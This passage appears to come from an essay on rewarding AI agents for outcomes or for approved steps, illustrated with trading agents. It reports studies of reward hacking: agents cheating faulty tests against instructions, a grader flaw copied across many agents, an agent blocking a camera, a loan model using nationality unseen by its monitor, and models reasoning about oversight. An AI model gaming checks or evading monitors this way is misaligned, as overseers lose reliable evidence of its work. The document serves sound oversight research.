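| Careful, unlucky | 0.3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.7 |
| Careless, lucky | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |

Outcome supervision on these two runs alone would make careless behavior more likely. Over thousands of runs, the luck should average out, so a developer with a good market simulator can reasonably train on outcomes. Step ratings can give a useful signal from fewer runs, but they train the model to do what the rater prefers, even when the rater is wrong.

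### Ought's safety argument

The research organisation Ought made the safety case for process supervision in April 2022. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes process-based systems as ones that divide a task into parts people can understand and whose reasoning steps are supervised directly.

*The spectrum* (Ought, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Outcome supervision would train the system to make decisions that look good once the results are known, whereas process supervision would train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, thinks are good before the results are known. Courts draw much the same distinction when they judge a trustee.

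Ought gives two reasons to prefer foresight. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. The effects of a policy, for example, may take decades to appear. Second, an agent that is never rewarded for outcomes has no incentive to game the outcome measure. Ought worries that a very capable system might find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do its job well.

Process supervision doesn't reward success that nobody can explain. If a trading agent got better prices by pausing for eleven minutes after each order, it would receive no credit for the pause until a supervisor saw a reason for it. This protects against hidden misconduct, but it also discards good methods that people don't yet understand.

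Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any one metric. Early image and language systems had more structured designs, but systems trained end to end replaced them. Ought therefore expected strong commercial pressure to train on outcomes.

### The mathematics experiments

Researchers first compared the two kinds of training on mathematics, where they can check both the answer and the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model on school word problems. The model got 23.5% of final answers wrong when trained on correct answers, and 22.3% wrong when trained to imitate people's worked solutions.

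The models differed in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained only on final answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters flagged would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting any that either flagged would raise it to 22.8%.

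Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched people's ratings of the steps more closely than they matched whether the final answers were correct. Using its predictions as rewards cut the rate of reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. Outcomes can therefore teach a model to recognise good procedure, at least in arithmetic. Bad working rarely leads to the right answer there, though in share trading it often leads to a profit.

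Step ratings also did better on final answers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023), which used harder problems and released 800,000 human ratings of individual steps. Its best system solved 78% of a representative set of problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome ratings at about 8% and explains that the step ratings were used to train a verifier, a model that scores another model's solutions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that step ratings produce a good verifier than that an agent trained against such a verifier will behave well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

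The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek then got strong results without step ratings. Its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 describes an early version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models, and reported that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step was correct. It also found that such models lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

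### Training agents in 2026

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that developers increasingly train tool-using agents on checks of the end state. They studied the retail tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service test that compares the final database with a target. Exchanging a product takes a chain of five to eight tool calls, including calls to find the customer, the order and the replacement. In 98% of runs, the check could detect progress at only one step, the final change to the database.

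Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the same attempts with different rewards. Before training, the model scored 0.522 on new tasks. A pass-or-fail reward lowered the score to 0.484. Partial credit for each correct database entry, given equally to every step, raised it from 0.522 to 0.563. When they gave the partial credit only to the steps that changed the database, the model scored 0.510, and giving it to random steps worked about as well. Crediting only the steps that change the database leaves out the look-ups the agent needs to make the exchange. The experiment covered a single training update, so longer training could have a different effect.

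Other methods add rewards for individual steps. Those described in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) include rewards for choosing a valid tool, supplying valid arguments, matching a reference solution and making apparent progress. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards reached 78.7% accuracy on one test and outperformed a version trained on outcomes alone. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents often fail because they left something out. A rater who checks each step may find no bad step to mark down.

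Step rewards can also encourage busywork. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers, with an AI judge rating each turn. At first, the ratings improved its tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the model reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its step ratings kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its results got worse.

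The best results came from using the step ratings early and then phasing them out. That version scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the benefit came on the longest type of task, which suggests that step ratings help most when the result comes long after the decisions that caused it.

Another remedy is to reward progress rather than each approved step. Suppose the agent's estimated chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when it first checks trading volume. That check earns a reward of 0.2. A second check that leaves the estimate at 0.5 earns nothing, and a step that lowers the estimate reduces the agent's total reward. *TRACE* (2026) similarly bases rewards on changes in estimated value, alongside an outcome reward. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), an AI judge gives a research agent credit for evidence that adds to what the agent has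 already found.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that an agent trained to maximise step rewards will reliably get the best outcome only if the actions with the best outcomes always have the highest total reward over the rest of the task. To check this condition, a designer needs to know a good deal about outcomes.

These studies mostly used small models, and the largest laboratories publish few details about how they reward their own agents.

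### Approving each step in advance

Step ratings don't prevent an agent from using an early step to make a later one look good. Suppose an agent proposes a benchmark for a sale, then proposes a plan, then makes the sale, and an overseer rates each step. The overseer gives 0.9 to a fair benchmark of $50.00 and 0.7 to an easy one of $49.90. The plan gets 0.8 either way, but the sale gets 0.5 against the fair benchmark and 0.9 against the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the sum of all three ratings, which is 2.2 for the fair benchmark and 2.4 for the easy one, so the agent learns to propose easy benchmarks.

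Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that leaves out the later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The credit for step *i* is

*r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>I</sup> + *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>A</sup>

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>I</sup> is the step's immediate reward and *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much it will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the step led to. In the example, the first step earns 0.9 for the fair benchmark and 0.7 for the easy one, so the agent learns to propose the fair one. It can still learn long plans, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer in advance.

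Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that it had not seen. When trained using MONA with the same ratings, it had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

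In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced that model's performance, but not the MONA model's. In a simple grid game, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, and MONA prevented this too.

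MONA's main drawback is lower performance. Almost by definition, an agent trained with it earns less measured reward, and the agent is unlikely to discover a brilliant selling method that the overseer would have rejected. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. If the overseer mistakenly rated the easy benchmark above the fair one, MONA would teach the agent to use the easy one.

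The method also depends on keeping results out of the approval. In one variation, a fixed copy of the model finished each loan decision and approval was based on the result, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues thought the AI systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A standard can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody is training the agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

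When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed fixed, so further training can't explain the difference.

Telling agents the standard in one sentence had a large effect by itself. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

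Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have learned the method from the recorded cheat. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. When agents were given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

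Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the problem also appeared in a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the agents had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the flaw had spread through their shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

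A firm whose trading agents share a log of approved sales could have the same problem. If one agent gets a sale into the log by measuring it against an easy benchmark, other agents may copy the method. The firm might also later use the approved sales as training examples. Vaid says it is not yet known whether training on an accepted cheat would cause lasting misbehaviour.

### Keeping some checks out of training

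Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The general reason is that a measure is weaker evidence about an agent once a developer has trained the agent on it.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example, adapted here to trading. Suppose a developer could build 100 agents, 10 of them loyal, and has a test that passes 90% of loyal agents and 10% of disloyal ones. If the developer uses the test only to reject agents, 9 loyal and 9 disloyal ones pass, so an agent that passes has a 50% chance of being loyal. If the developer instead trains all 100 to pass, and the disloyal ones learn to do so without becoming loyal, an agent that passes has only a 10% chance of being loyal.

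Real tests probably fall between these extremes. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that training against a monitor can reduce cheating but also make the monitor less reliable (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026). Training against a model's visible reasoning can likewise remove the evidence of misconduct without stopping it.

For a court, an agent's good marks on a checklist are weaker evidence of its diligence if the developer trained it on that checklist. But controls that separate software enforces, such as a program that blocks every sale below $49, work however the developer trained the agent.

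However, a standard does not improve agents' conduct if nobody trains on it. If developers never reward agents for disclosing commissions, agents may keep hiding them even when a regulator has excellent evidence that they do. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge, and that this has worked fairly well so far. It recommends using some of these measures in training and keeping others for evaluation.

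*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, shows when training on a test pays off. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent is loyal after it passes are

(chance that a loyal agent passes ÷ chance that a disloyal agent passes) × odds of loyalty before the test

If the test is kept out of training, the odds that an agent that passes is loyal are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (10 ÷ 90) = 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose training on the test makes 60 of the 100 agents loyal but lets every agent pass. Passing no longer distinguishes loyal agents from disloyal ones, but an agent that passes now has a 60% chance of being loyal. If training makes only 30 of them loyal, that chance is 30%, and the developer would have done better to keep the test out of training. The developer needs another test that still works to find out whether the number is 60 or 30.

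A regulator can reconcile these aims by publishing the rule and keeping the test cases secret. Firms need to know that their agents must not steer customers towards whoever pays a commission, and developers should train agents to obey that rule. Neither firms nor developers need to know which products, venues and customer descriptions the regulator will use in its tests.

Keeping tests secret won't be enough if agents can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that o3 and some newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning continued. Tests that use real orders should be harder to recognise. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that checks can weaken even when developers keep them out of training, so a regulator should regularly try its tests on agents with known faults.

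Outside reviewers could also examine the training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes giving them access to reward signals, training environments and intermediate versions of a model. For a trading agent, this access would show whether the developer had rewarded the agent for price, procedure or the operator's income, and which tests the developer had already used.

Reviewers should also ask how many versions failed. If every version a developer builds is disloyal and each has a 10% chance of passing a secret test, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. A regulator that saw only the version that passed would not know that earlier ones had failed.
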